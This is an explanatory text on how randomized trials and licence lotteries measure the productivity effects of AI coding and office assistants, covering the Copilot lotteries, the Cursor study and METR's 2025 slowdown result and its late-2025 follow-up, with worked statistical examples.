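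One session also can't separate a lasting gain from the effect of novelty. In the writing trial, the ChatGPT group was more excited and more worried about AI than the control group after the session, but both differences were gone two weeks later. Participants also worked under time pressure and for bonuses tied to speed or quality, whereas a salary may reward visible effort or a personal style. Later researchers tried to make trials somewhat more realistic by randomizing tasks that developers had chosen from their own work.

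An accurate estimate for one task is weak evidence about a whole job. If a manager spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, and ChatGPT cuts that time by 40%, she saves four hours, or 10% of her week. If she then uses those hours to write longer memos, her colleagues may spend as much extra time reading them.

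## Licences given out by lottery, from 2022

To learn how an AI tool affects a whole job, a company can give out licences by lottery while everyone does their usual work. The winners get the tool inside the software they already use, and the losers carry on as before. Winners decide which tasks to use it for and whether to use it at all. The results therefore include the effects of interruptions and unsuitable tasks, which a set assignment leaves out, and of the many winners who rarely use the tool.

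### Coding assistants at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three lotteries for GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the lotteries to decide how widely to adopt the tool, and later shared the data. The main outcome was the number of *pull requests* each developer completed per week. A pull request is a batch of code changes submitted for colleagues to review before it joins the main program, and Cui and colleagues count each one as a completed task.

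In September 2022 Microsoft emailed about half of 1,746 developers an invitation to use a coding assistant. After two weeks only 8.5% of them had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5% within two weeks. In the control group, 0.5% had access because they were working on related products. By April other developers in the control group had heard about coding assistants and were asking for one, so Microsoft ended the trial early and gave everyone access.

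Accenture began its trial in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia and gave licences to 61% of them by lottery. It offered the winners a training session and asked managers to encourage them. Just over 60% of the winners started using Copilot within two months, and only one developer in the control group got access before the company opened it to that group in December. The manufacturer had no permanent control group. It used a lottery to choose the week in autumn 2023 when each team would be invited, and all 3,054 developers had invitations within six weeks. At all three companies, 30% to 40% of the developers who could use Copilot never tried it.

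### From winning a licence to using it

Because so many winners ignored the tool, the gap in output between winners and losers understates what it did for the people who used it. This gap is the effect of assignment. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect, so researchers keep the groups as the lottery formed them and divide by the difference in use:

effect of use = (winners' average output − losers' average output) / (share of winners using the tool − share of losers using it)

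Suppose 100 developers win a licence and 100 lose. The winners finish an average of 10.6 tasks a month and the losers 10, so the effect of assignment is 0.6 tasks. If 60 winners use the tool and no losers do, the effect of use is 0.6 / 0.6, or one task a month. This calculation attributes all of the winners' 60 extra tasks to the 60 users. If ten losers also used the tool, the effect of use would be 0.6 / (0.6 − 0.1), or 1.2 tasks, because the losers' average already includes some of the tool's benefit.

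The estimated effect applies only to people who use the tool because they won the lottery, not to those who would never open it. At Microsoft, for example, the first people to respond to an invitation might be junior developers who read every email and have the most to gain, or people who write little code and so have time to read their email.

A manager who plans to offer licences and let staff decide whether to use them needs the effect of assignment. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft it was 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8 points. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. The usual margin of error is about twice that, or 7.6 points, so the true effect could easily have been zero. The effect of use over the same weeks was 22%. Together, the two effects imply that the percentage of lottery winners using the assistant was, on average, only about 18 points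 higher than the percentage of losers using it. The difference was this small because most winners signed up near the end.

For their main results Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks in which winners and losers differed most in their use of Copilot:

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Rise in pull requests from using Copilot | 27.4% | 17.9% | 54.0% |
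| Standard error, in points | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |
| Share of the pooled result | 64% | 30% | 6% |

Pooling the three estimates gives a rise of 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The individual estimates range from 18% to 54%, but each is so imprecise that chance alone could explain the differences.

The pooled result weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error, so less precise estimates count less. The manufacturer had 62% of the developers but only about 6% of the weight, and the pooled result mostly reflects Microsoft. All the estimates are imprecise because developers' output varies so much. Even at Microsoft, a typical developer-week contained no pull requests and one contained 892, so Cui and colleagues capped extreme values.

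The 26% also depends on choices that the researchers made after the trials. Weighting the weeks by the difference in use is a sensible way to gain precision, but without it the pooled gain is 18.7%, with a standard error of 15.1. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial in April 2023, after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37, and some of its records of who used Copilot were missing. Including it lowers the 26% to 21.3%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), the trials' entry in a public registry, dates from October 2024, after all of them had ended, so nobody had committed to one analysis in advance.

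Cui and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences comparison, which doesn't rely on the lottery. It gave a pooled gain of 6.2%, with a standard error of only 1.7 percentage points. The estimate for Microsoft was much lower than the lottery estimate (7.6% against 27.4%), and the one for Accenture was much higher (52.7% against 17.9%). Chance may explain part of these gaps. The difference-in-differences estimate is more precise, but it also assumes that the groups compared would have followed parallel trends without the assistant.

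### When the lottery itself changes how people work

The formula assumes that winning a licence changes output only by leading people to use the tool. This would be false if winners worked harder because they felt chosen, or if losers worked less because they were disappointed. If 0.2 of the 0.6-task gap in the example of 200 developers came from losers working less, the tool's real contribution would be 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67 tasks per user, but the formula would still give one task per user.

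Low take-up magnifies this error, because the formula divides the difference in output between lottery winners and losers by the difference in their use. In Microsoft's first 29 weeks, use differed by 18 percentage points, so the division multiplied the output gap by nearly six. If discouragement had lowered the losers' output by 1%, it would have added almost six points to the estimated effect of use.

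People who lost the lottery at Microsoft probably had little reason to react at first, because they received no message about the study and the trial began before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had heard of such tools. That had changed by the spring, when some of them were asking for access. The main estimate gives those weeks the most weight. The winners had read an email that promoted Copilot as a way to be more productive. At Accenture, the winners also received training and encouragement from their managers, and a manager's attention might raise the output of someone who never opens the tool.

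Researchers can test the assumption that a licence affects performance only through use of the tool by looking at companies where hardly anyone uses it. If lottery winners at such a company still outperform losers, something other than use must be responsible. A trial that covers many companies would most easily provide the data for this check.

### Office software at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 66 large firms gave randomly chosen staff a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot between September 2023 and October 2024. This assistant, a different product from GitHub Copilot, works inside Outlook (email), Teams (video meetings) and Word. It can summarize an email chain, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a meeting. Half of the 7,137 participants got a licence, and the researchers followed most of them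 for six months. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, and its marketing team had recruited the firms.

Over 90% of the winners used the assistant at least once, but the average winner used it in 41% of the weeks. Across firms, this average ranged from 6.3% to 75%. A worker's firm predicted use better than their type of work did.

Microsoft's software recorded what people did but not what they wrote. The table gives weekly averages, except for the time to finish a shared document, which is counted from the first edit until the document is nearly complete and includes nights and weekends.

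| | Before the trial | Effect of assignment | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
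| Documents finished | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Time to finish a shared document | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |

Winners spent less time on email while answering as many conversations. They did not spend less time in meetings, although they used the assistant more often in Teams than in any other program. Dillon and colleagues attribute this to workers being able to reorganize their own inboxes without asking anyone, but not to shorten a meeting unless the others agree. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a report on the first 56 firms, suggests instead that people may do more of their work in meetings when meetings improve. A team that gets automatic notes might hold its brainstorming sessions live, which would use up any time it saved. However, the types of meeting people attended barely changed, which favours the first explanation.

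The 3.6-hour figure is less reliable than the 1.3. To calculate it, Dillon and colleagues divided 1.3 by the difference between lottery winners and losers in the share who used the assistant in at least half the weeks. The two figures imply a difference of about 36 percentage points. This method attributes the whole saving to these regular users, but the assistant probably also saved some time for people who used it less often. If so, 3.6 hours is too high.

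A revision in November 2025 counted users more broadly. Dillon and colleagues report that 80% of the lottery winners used the assistant in the second half of the trial, and that these users saved two hours a week. The effect of use therefore ranges from under two hours to over three and a half, depending on who counts as a user. The effect of being assigned a licence does not depend on that definition.

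### Colleagues with and without a licence

Spillover can distort these lotteries too. For example, two developers on one team might each complete ten pull requests a month. One wins a licence and completes twelve, while the other has to review the extra code and drops to nine. In a lottery between individuals, comparing the two gives a difference of three pull requests, though the pair's total rose by only one.

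Drawing lots for whole teams limits this but costs precision, because teammates share deadlines, managers and projects, and their output rises and falls together. Microsoft drew lots by team for 1,130 of its developers and individually for the other 616. A standard formula gives the number of individually randomized workers who would supply the same information:

equivalent number = number of workers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

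Here m is the team size, and ρ is the correlation between teammates' output, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Microsoft's teams averaged 6.2 people. If ρ were 0.2, the divisor would be 1 + 5.2 × 0.2 = 2.04, and the trial's 1,130 developers would give about as much precision as 550 drawn individually. Correlation within teams also reduced the precision of the manufacturer's trial, as did its short six-week window. That trial had almost ten times as many developers as Accenture's, but its estimate had more than twice the standard error.

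Some benefits of AI may appear only when a whole team has it, and a lottery between individuals can't detect them. In the office-software trial, the median participant had one close colleague with a licence. Dillon and colleagues compared participants who had more licensed colleagues with those who had fewer, and found no clear differences. The time to complete documents written with others fell by 54 hours in the group with more licensed colleagues and by 18 hours in the other, but chance could explain the difference. Even in the first group, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, so the trial could not show what happens when everyone on a team changes how they work.

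### Do the gains last?

A six-month trial can reveal changes that a single session cannot, such as the shrinking gains in longer studies of classroom computers. In the office-software trial, 55% of the lottery winners used the assistant in the first week, when many were curious and some firms ran training sessions. The share fell to about 37% and stayed there for the last two months. The time saved on email appeared in the first month and did not fall before the trial ended.

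If the saving per licence stayed near 1.3 hours, the saving per active user rose from 2.4 hours (1.3 / 0.55) to 3.5 hours (1.3 / 0.37). People may have learned to use the assistant better, or those who gained little from it may have stopped using it, which would raise the average among the rest even if no one improved.

A stable average can therefore conceal a change in what produces it, and the same average can come from tools with very different futures. Here are two invented companies where novelty wears off:

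| Gain in output | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A: novelty | 8% | 4% | 2% | 0% | |
| Company A: growing skill | 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% | |
| Company A: total | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Company B: novelty only | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2% | 10% |

A report that gave only the four-month average would make the companies look identical, although A should keep its 10% gain and B's will soon be gone. Monthly figures would show B's gain shrinking, but not that A's had changed from enthusiasm to skill, since a tool that added 10% from the first day would produce the same flat line. Trials that end after a month are the most misleading, because they would put B's gain at twice A's.

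The three developer trials provide little evidence on whether the gain grows as developers learn to use the tool. Cui and colleagues split the results into the first three months after a developer adopted Copilot and the time after that. The lottery estimates of the gain were 32.4% and 31.5%, but with standard errors of about 20 points, so the gain could have doubled or vanished. The comparison that doesn't rely on the lottery gave a gain of 2% at first and 11% later. That rise could reflect learning, but it could also have occurred because developers who gained little stopped using Copilot, or because adopters were already improving faster. A lottery can't settle the question once the developers who lost it have the tool too.

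*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found a temporary gain from using Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once and run the program to check its work. Developers can store instructions for Cursor in a settings file, so the researchers searched GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, for projects that contained one. They found 806 that had added the file between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these to 1,380 projects that had never added one but had the same main programming language and similar past activity, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

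In the first month with Cursor, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second. After two months, neither measure was reliably higher than in the matched projects. Two signs of poorer quality persisted, as automatic checks produced 30% more warnings about possible faults and a standard measure of how hard code is to understand rose by 42%.

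Messier code slows later work, which may explain why the early gain in speed faded. But He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to triple, or warnings rise fivefold, to cancel the boost from Cursor, and neither rose nearly that much. They think it more likely that developers were excited at first, then ran into the tool's limits and used it less. Consistent with this, the gain did not fade in months when someone was still editing the Cursor settings file. This is weak evidence, though, because people edit settings files in months when they are busy with the project anyway.

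Developers chose whether and when to adopt Cursor, rather than being assigned it by lottery. A developer might install it just as she starts a large new feature, and the burst of code would then come partly from the feature and fade when she finished it. Matching projects on their past activity can't account for what their owners were about to do. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, who could stop using the tool as soon as it annoyed them. Employees whose company pays for the tool and expects them to use it may persist for longer. Cursor and the models behind it have improved greatly since the study ended in August 2025, so the study is now most useful as a warning against short trials.

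### More code changes, or more work done

All of these studies had to use measures of output that software can count. A lottery makes the two groups of developers comparable, but not their pull requests, because the AI may change what goes into one. Suppose a developer used to add a feature in a single carefully tested pull request. With an assistant, she submits the feature in an hour, then a second pull request to fix a fault in it and a third to correct that fix. Her count has tripled, although the customer gets the same feature. The AI could also lower her count by helping her put a week's worth of changes into one large pull request.

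At Accenture, Copilot users ran 92% more *builds*, in which the computer turns code into a working program. The share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, commits did not rise, and the 18% rise in pull requests could have been due to chance. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have accepted the AI's suggestions and then built the program to see whether they worked. If so, the number of builds partly measures trial and error.

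In the Cursor study, the size of the effect depended heavily on the measure. Averaged over the months after adoption, lines of code rose by 29%, while commits rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Line counts also reward verbose code. A programmer who replaces 500 repetitive lines with 50 clear ones has improved the software, but she is credited with a tenth as many lines as the original programmer. In the Cursor projects, He and colleagues found that code was about 9% more complex, even after they allowed for each project's size and pace.

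At Microsoft, reviewers approved a roughly 10% larger share of pull requests from Copilot users, and other signs of quality, such as conflicts between different people's changes, did not clearly get worse. This is some evidence that the extra pull requests were real work. However, reviewers can miss faults that appear months later, and they may check each piece of code less carefully when they receive more of it.

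Email time has the opposite weakness, since it measures time spent and not what the worker produced. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the office-software trial shows how hard it is to measure anything beyond speed on this scale. The measure of speed may also be slightly inaccurate. Outlook starts timing when someone opens an email and stops after 15 minutes without another. A worker who asks the assistant's separate chat window to summarize her inbox opens fewer emails, and the records may miss the time she spends reading the summary. Regular users did open about 21 fewer emails a week, out of roughly 158.

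Regular users also gained four hours a week of "concentration time", which the researchers defined as stretches of at least half an hour in the working day without Outlook. This measure rises almost automatically when email time falls, so the gain may not be a separate benefit. Regular users did not finish more documents or spend clearly more time writing in Word, and the researchers could not tell from the records whether these users did better work, took on tasks outside Microsoft's programs or spent longer on breaks.

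## A coin flip for each coding task, 2025

In the first half of 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that measured how long each programming task took instead of how many tasks a developer finished. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers averaged five years' experience on their project, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

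Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any likely to take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Otherwise, the developer could not use generative AI. On the AI-allowed tasks, most developers worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models for coding.

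The developers usually recorded their screens, logged their working time and submitted the code for other contributors to review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Each task was randomized separately, so the control group was the 110 tasks without AI rather than a separate group of people.

### Fixing the task before the coin flip

The licence lotteries counted pull requests, and AI can change how much work goes into one. METR avoided this problem by timing tasks that developers had described in advance, however many pull requests each took. The time included correcting the AI's first version.

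Flipping the coin after developers had listed their tasks matters as much as flipping it separately for each task. If they had known in advance which tasks would allow AI, they could have put the tedious tasks that suit AI in that group.

Even with a fixed task description, a developer with AI might add extra tests or polish that she would otherwise have skipped. AI-allowed tasks produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, though chance could explain the difference. Becker and colleagues asked the developers whether AI had led them to do more than the task required, and those who said it had were slowed down less than the others. This is evidence against extra work as the cause of the slowdown, though it relies on the developers' own impressions.

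### Why 16 developers can be enough

Microsoft's lottery involved over 1,700 developers and still had a margin of error of about 26 points. METR could work with far fewer people because it compared each developer's tasks with AI allowed to the same developer's tasks without it.

Here is an invented example. Some developers are faster than others, with a standard deviation of 30%, and each developer's tasks vary by 60% around her own average. If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from eight others, with 15 tasks each, both kinds of variation would have blurred the result:

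standard error = √(2 × (0.30² / 8 + 0.60² / 120)) ≈ 0.17

With a coin flip for each task, a fast developer is fast on both sides of the comparison, so her speed nearly cancels out:

standard error = √(2 × 0.60² / 120) ≈ 0.08

The first design would need about 76 developers to match the precision that the second gets from 16.

The drawback is that the same person works under both conditions, so working in one may affect her work in the other. A developer who learns from the AI how an unfamiliar part of her project works can use that knowledge in her next task without AI. Randomizing tasks also doesn't make the 16 developers more representative of programmers in general.

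### From 34% to 19%

METR wanted to estimate this quantity:

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A result of −50% means that tasks took half as long with AI, and +100% means they took twice as long. In the raw averages, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer.

However, the tasks assigned to the AI side were slightly harder. Before the coin flips, the developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, and the others 106. A 9% difference like this can easily arise by chance. Adjusting for it reduces the slowdown to about 23% (1.34 / 1.09).

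METR made the adjustment task by task, with a regression:

log(time) = a + b × (AI allowed) + d × log(forecast time without AI)

"AI allowed" is 1 or 0, so b is the effect of allowing AI on the log of the time taken, for tasks with the same forecast. The estimate of b was about 0.17, and e^0.17 is about 1.19, so tasks took about 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flips, so the assignment cannot have influenced the forecasts, and adjusting for them makes the estimate more precise without biasing it. The forecasts also account for most of the differences in speed between developers.

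The remaining few points come from the logarithms, which treat a task that grows from 30 minutes to an hour the same as one that grows from two hours to four. Suppose a developer has two one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for one and doubles it for the other. The average of the logarithms doesn't change, but her total working time rises from 2 hours to 2.5, or by 25%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's published data, found that times were more spread out when AI was allowed. It reproduced the 19% but also calculated that AI increased the developers' total hours by 24%. The 19% better describes a typical task, while someone paying for the work would care more about the total hours.

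METR's 95% confidence interval for the increase in task time runs from 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* used a method designed for small samples and got an interval from −0.2% to about 42%, which just includes no effect. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large speedup for these developers, but only modest evidence for a slowdown. A 19% increase in time means about 16% less work per hour (1 / 1.19 = 0.84), not 19% less.

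### The gap between felt and measured speed

Nobody predicted the result, including the outside experts whom METR had also asked for forecasts. METR had told them how the trial worked and how much experience the developers had with AI, and had offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

| | Change in task time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the coin flips | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
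| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers' forecasts were 43 percentage points away from the measured result. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) expresses this gap as tasks taking about 56% longer than the developers expected (1.19 / 0.76). That figure is correct only if their forecasts for working without AI were accurate on average.

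The developers' estimate afterwards is more surprising, because they had logged the time for every task and still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of it. But they could only compare those times with a guess at how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

AI also changes how the time feels. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may have mistaken less effort for less time, or thought easier work was worth the extra time.

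METR (2025) considered presenting the gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result as its main finding, ahead of the slowdown, because the evidence for the gap was stronger. Even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the developers' later estimate would be wrong by 22 points. METR also thought the gap was more likely than the slowdown to appear in other settings.

The size of the gap calls for some caution. The developers forecast each task separately beforehand but gave one estimate for the whole study afterwards, which depends more on memory. They also read in the recruitment material that they might like to know "if AI actually speeds you up", which hints at the expected answer.

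The times the developers forecast correlated at about 0.6 with the times they took, both with and without AI. They were not slowed down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, a third or more. They knew roughly which tasks suited the AI, but overestimated the savings across the board. An employer could reasonably ask staff where an AI tool helps most while ignoring their estimates of how many hours it saves.

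On the podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Patrick McKenzie told Becker about a programming job he had expected to take eight hours, which took 37 minutes with AI. McKenzie had timestamps for the 37 minutes, but the eight hours was a forecast. Becker answered that he now had some reason to doubt such reports, including his own. Because the trial was small, he would not say that people always overestimate their gains, but he thought their estimates were unreliable. The same doubt applies to surveys in which technical workers estimate how much AI speeds them up.

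### Checks on the design

Becker and colleagues did not expect a slowdown. They examined 21 possible explanations for it, including several potential flaws in the trial.

Some developers might not have followed their random assignments. METR had people watch a sample of the recordings and label what the developer was doing. They found AI use in 3 of the 54 recordings where METR had forbidden it, and at least one case was apparently accidental. METR had already excluded another developer and all of that person's tasks for widespread cheating. Developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the 44 recordings where it was allowed.

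Both kinds of departure from assignment make the two sides more alike, so they can't have caused the slowdown. If anything, they hid part of it, because the 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI, whether or not developers used it. In the labelled recordings, AI use differed between the two sides by about 78 percentage points (83.6 − 5.6). Dividing 19 by 0.78, as in the licence lotteries, suggests that tasks took roughly a quarter longer when developers used AI. This figure is crude because the labellers started with the shorter recordings.

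Selective dropping of tasks is a more serious threat. If developers gave up on hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks would be easier and AI would look worse than it is. Developers left 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%. Developers also deliberately abandoned 24 other tasks, 11 of them because the work turned out to be too hard, and told METR that the AI rule did not affect these decisions. The final split was 136 AI-allowed tasks to 110 no-AI tasks. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so some no-AI tasks may have been dropped without being recorded.

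The developers also timed themselves, and people who like AI might round down when they use it. When METR used the length of the screen recordings instead, the slowdown was 25%, compared with 24% using the developers' own figures for the same tasks. Reviewers had not yet looked at 27 finished tasks, so METR filled in an average for the time spent on corrections after review. When it instead assumed an extra hour of corrections for one group of tasks and none for the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. The slowdown was 24% among developers who used similar editing programs with and without AI, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause.

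METR could not test whether the order of work mattered, because developers chose which task to do next after they knew the results of the coin flips. A developer who did the no-AI tasks in the morning and the AI tasks in the evening would have made AI look slow. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) made this one of his main objections in *Are developers finally out of a job*. He argued that a developer may get better with a new tool after eight tasks, or be tired by the fourth, so the time for one task depends on more than its own coin flip. He also objected that the trial had no control group because all 16 developers worked under both conditions. This objection is mostly about terminology, since the 110 no-AI tasks served as a control group. Letting developers choose the order was a real weakness, and randomizing the order as well as the use of AI would have removed much of it.

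### Reactions that METR did and did not test

Everyone in the trial knew which tasks allowed AI. This knowledge could affect people differently than in a trial that randomizes developers, because METR randomized tasks and nobody spent the whole study without AI. A developer could still resent having to do a particular task without AI, or rush through it to prove that she didn't need it. METR tested for only some of the possible reactions.

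| Reaction | What METR did about it |
|---|---|
| Contamination (AI use on no-AI tasks) | Checked 54 recordings and found 3 cases |
| Novelty, or inexperience that fades | Left out each developer's first AI-allowed tasks, up to eight of them, and found a similar slowdown |
| Using AI more than usual because of the study | Asked the developers, with unclear results |
| Being watched | Asked about it in interviews, but had no unobserved tasks to compare |
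| Belief in AI | Recorded forecasts, but did not vary what people believed |
| Rivalry or discouragement on no-AI tasks | No direct test |
| Learning carried from AI tasks to no-AI tasks | No direct test |

Overuse could explain part of the slowdown. METR told developers to use AI as much or as little as they found helpful, so a developer who always knew when AI would help would never have been slower when allowed to use it. But several said that being in the study had led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. Becker and colleagues compared these developers with those who had used AI as normal, but they report a greater slowdown for the first group in one place and a similar slowdown in another. The groups were too small to show which is right.

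Being watched might have made the no-AI tasks unusually fast. One participant, who maintains a million-line program that imitates a web browser, reported never getting distracted while recording. On an ordinary day, work without AI might include more interruptions, and AI might then compare better. Rivalry would also speed up the no-AI tasks, while discouragement would slow them down, and METR's data can't show which effect was larger.

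The developers were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry, but that applied to both kinds of task. METR considered a bonus for each finished task but rejected it because developers might have split up their tasks or lowered their standards. Another participant wrote that having too much else to do was reason enough not to drag the work out.

### Few people, new tools and old code

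Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, and the rest were faster. Because there were only 16 of them, a second trial with different volunteers might have found something quite different. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* put the probability that AI slows such developers down on average at 71% to 79%, assuming that trials of AI coding tools vary about as much as repeated trials in medicine or economics do. With much vaguer assumptions, the probability was 66%. A single trial can't show how much trials vary, so these estimates depend heavily on the variation assumed. They are still a useful reminder that METR's interval of 2% to 39% doesn't cover all the uncertainty.

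Many critics blamed the slowdown on inexperience. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor, and suspected that the trial had mostly measured the effects of a steep learning curve. The one developer then known to have more than 50 hours of practice with Cursor had been faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Adding their tasks reduced the apparent 25% time saving among experienced users to about zero.

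Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, replied to Willison that inexperience doesn't explain why the result differed from those of earlier trials, which had found gains among people with no more experience of their tools. He also said that over 90% of the developers already had reasonable experience of prompting chatbots, which outside reviewers had considered the important skill before anyone knew the result. Rush conceded that the trial could not detect skills that might appear only after hundreds of hours of use.

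He also noted a problem with the baseline, which is that programmers who have used AI heavily for years may have become worse at working without it. A trial of such people would find a larger gain from AI, but part of that gain would come from their weaker unaided work. METR's developers had moderate AI experience and had kept their old skills, so the trial compared AI with a strong baseline.

The maintainer of the browser program also doubted that inexperience was the main cause, because Cursor's agent had been easy to learn. The time went into supervising it. The agent didn't follow the project's conventions when it wrote tests, even with many examples in neighbouring folders, and it got stuck on simple jobs such as putting filenames in alphabetical order. When asked to add some new web features, the model kept adding a constant that wasn't in the official specification. One AI-allowed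 task with a forecast of 30 minutes took more than four hours. Repetitive work was more fun with the agent because getting it to do everything became a kind of game, but the maintainer didn't think it was faster.

Becker and colleagues find it most plausible that the slowdown came from the nature of the projects and how well the developers knew them. The developers already knew where everything was and why odd-looking lines had to stay, and nobody had written this down for a model to read. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown also seemed larger on tasks they knew well, though the evidence for this is moderate. Becker and colleagues accept that the result doesn't carry over to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could have saved a lot of time even in early 2025.

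The 19% result also doesn't show how fast programmers work with current systems. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with models that are now several generations out of date, and usually worked on one task with one agent. The browser maintainer would now prefer to run several agents at once and review their work as it arrives, so that a stuck agent would waste little time. By early 2026, METR (2026) judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but a follow-up trial could not measure by how much because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without it.

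## Workers who will not work without AI, 2025 and 2026

METR started its follow-up trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools. Ten of the original 16 programmers came back, and METR recruited another 47, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. The 57 programmers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR randomized the tasks as before, but paid the programmers $50 an hour instead of $150.

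By February 2026 METR no longer trusted the results of its developer productivity experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, attributed the problem mainly to developers' reluctance to work without AI. Some had declined to take part, and others had kept certain tasks out of the trial.

| | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
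|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 ranges include zero. The returning developers' result differs greatly from the earlier slowdown, but the earlier figure covers all 16 developers, and the six who stayed away may have differed from the ten who came back.

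### Tasks that never reached the coin flip

One developer from the first trial wrote that they felt "torn" between helping METR and using AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, since any submitted task had an even chance of having to be done without it. METR paid by the hour, but at a third of the old rate, and it thinks the pay cut made the problem worse.

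Developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. This kept them from steering tedious tasks towards the AI group, but they could still leave those tasks off the list.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. Half are bugs in code she knows well, where AI saves 10% of her time. The other half are tests to write, where it saves 60%. Her average saving across all the tasks is 35%. She dreads writing tests by hand, so she keeps four in five of the test-writing tasks out of the trial.

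| | All her tasks | Tasks she submits | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing familiar bugs | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| Writing tests | 50 | 10 | 60% |
| Average saving | 35% | 18% | |

The trial's figure comes from the 60 tasks she submitted:

(50 × 10% + 10 × 60%) / 60 = 18.3%

The coin flips are still fair, and 18% is correct for those 60 tasks, so a larger trial would not remove the bias. The size of the bias also depends heavily on how many tasks she withholds. If she withheld only one in five of the test-writing tasks, the trial would show 32%. METR could not use its timings to distinguish these cases, because it has no timings for withheld tasks.

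### Is METR's figure a lower bound?

METR argued that its late-2025 estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's true effect, because the trial was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain. This holds only if the missing tasks would really have gained more. In the example, the true average saving is

0.6 × 18.3% + 0.4 × (saving on the withheld tasks)

If AI saves 60% of the time on the withheld tasks, the true average saving is 35%. If it saves only 10%, the true average is 15%, and the trial's estimate of 18% is too high. Developers withhold tasks on which they expect AI to save time, and in the early-2025 trial they overestimated the savings by 43 percentage points.

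A blogger used METR's published data to examine this point. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This difference is in the direction developers expected, which supports METR.

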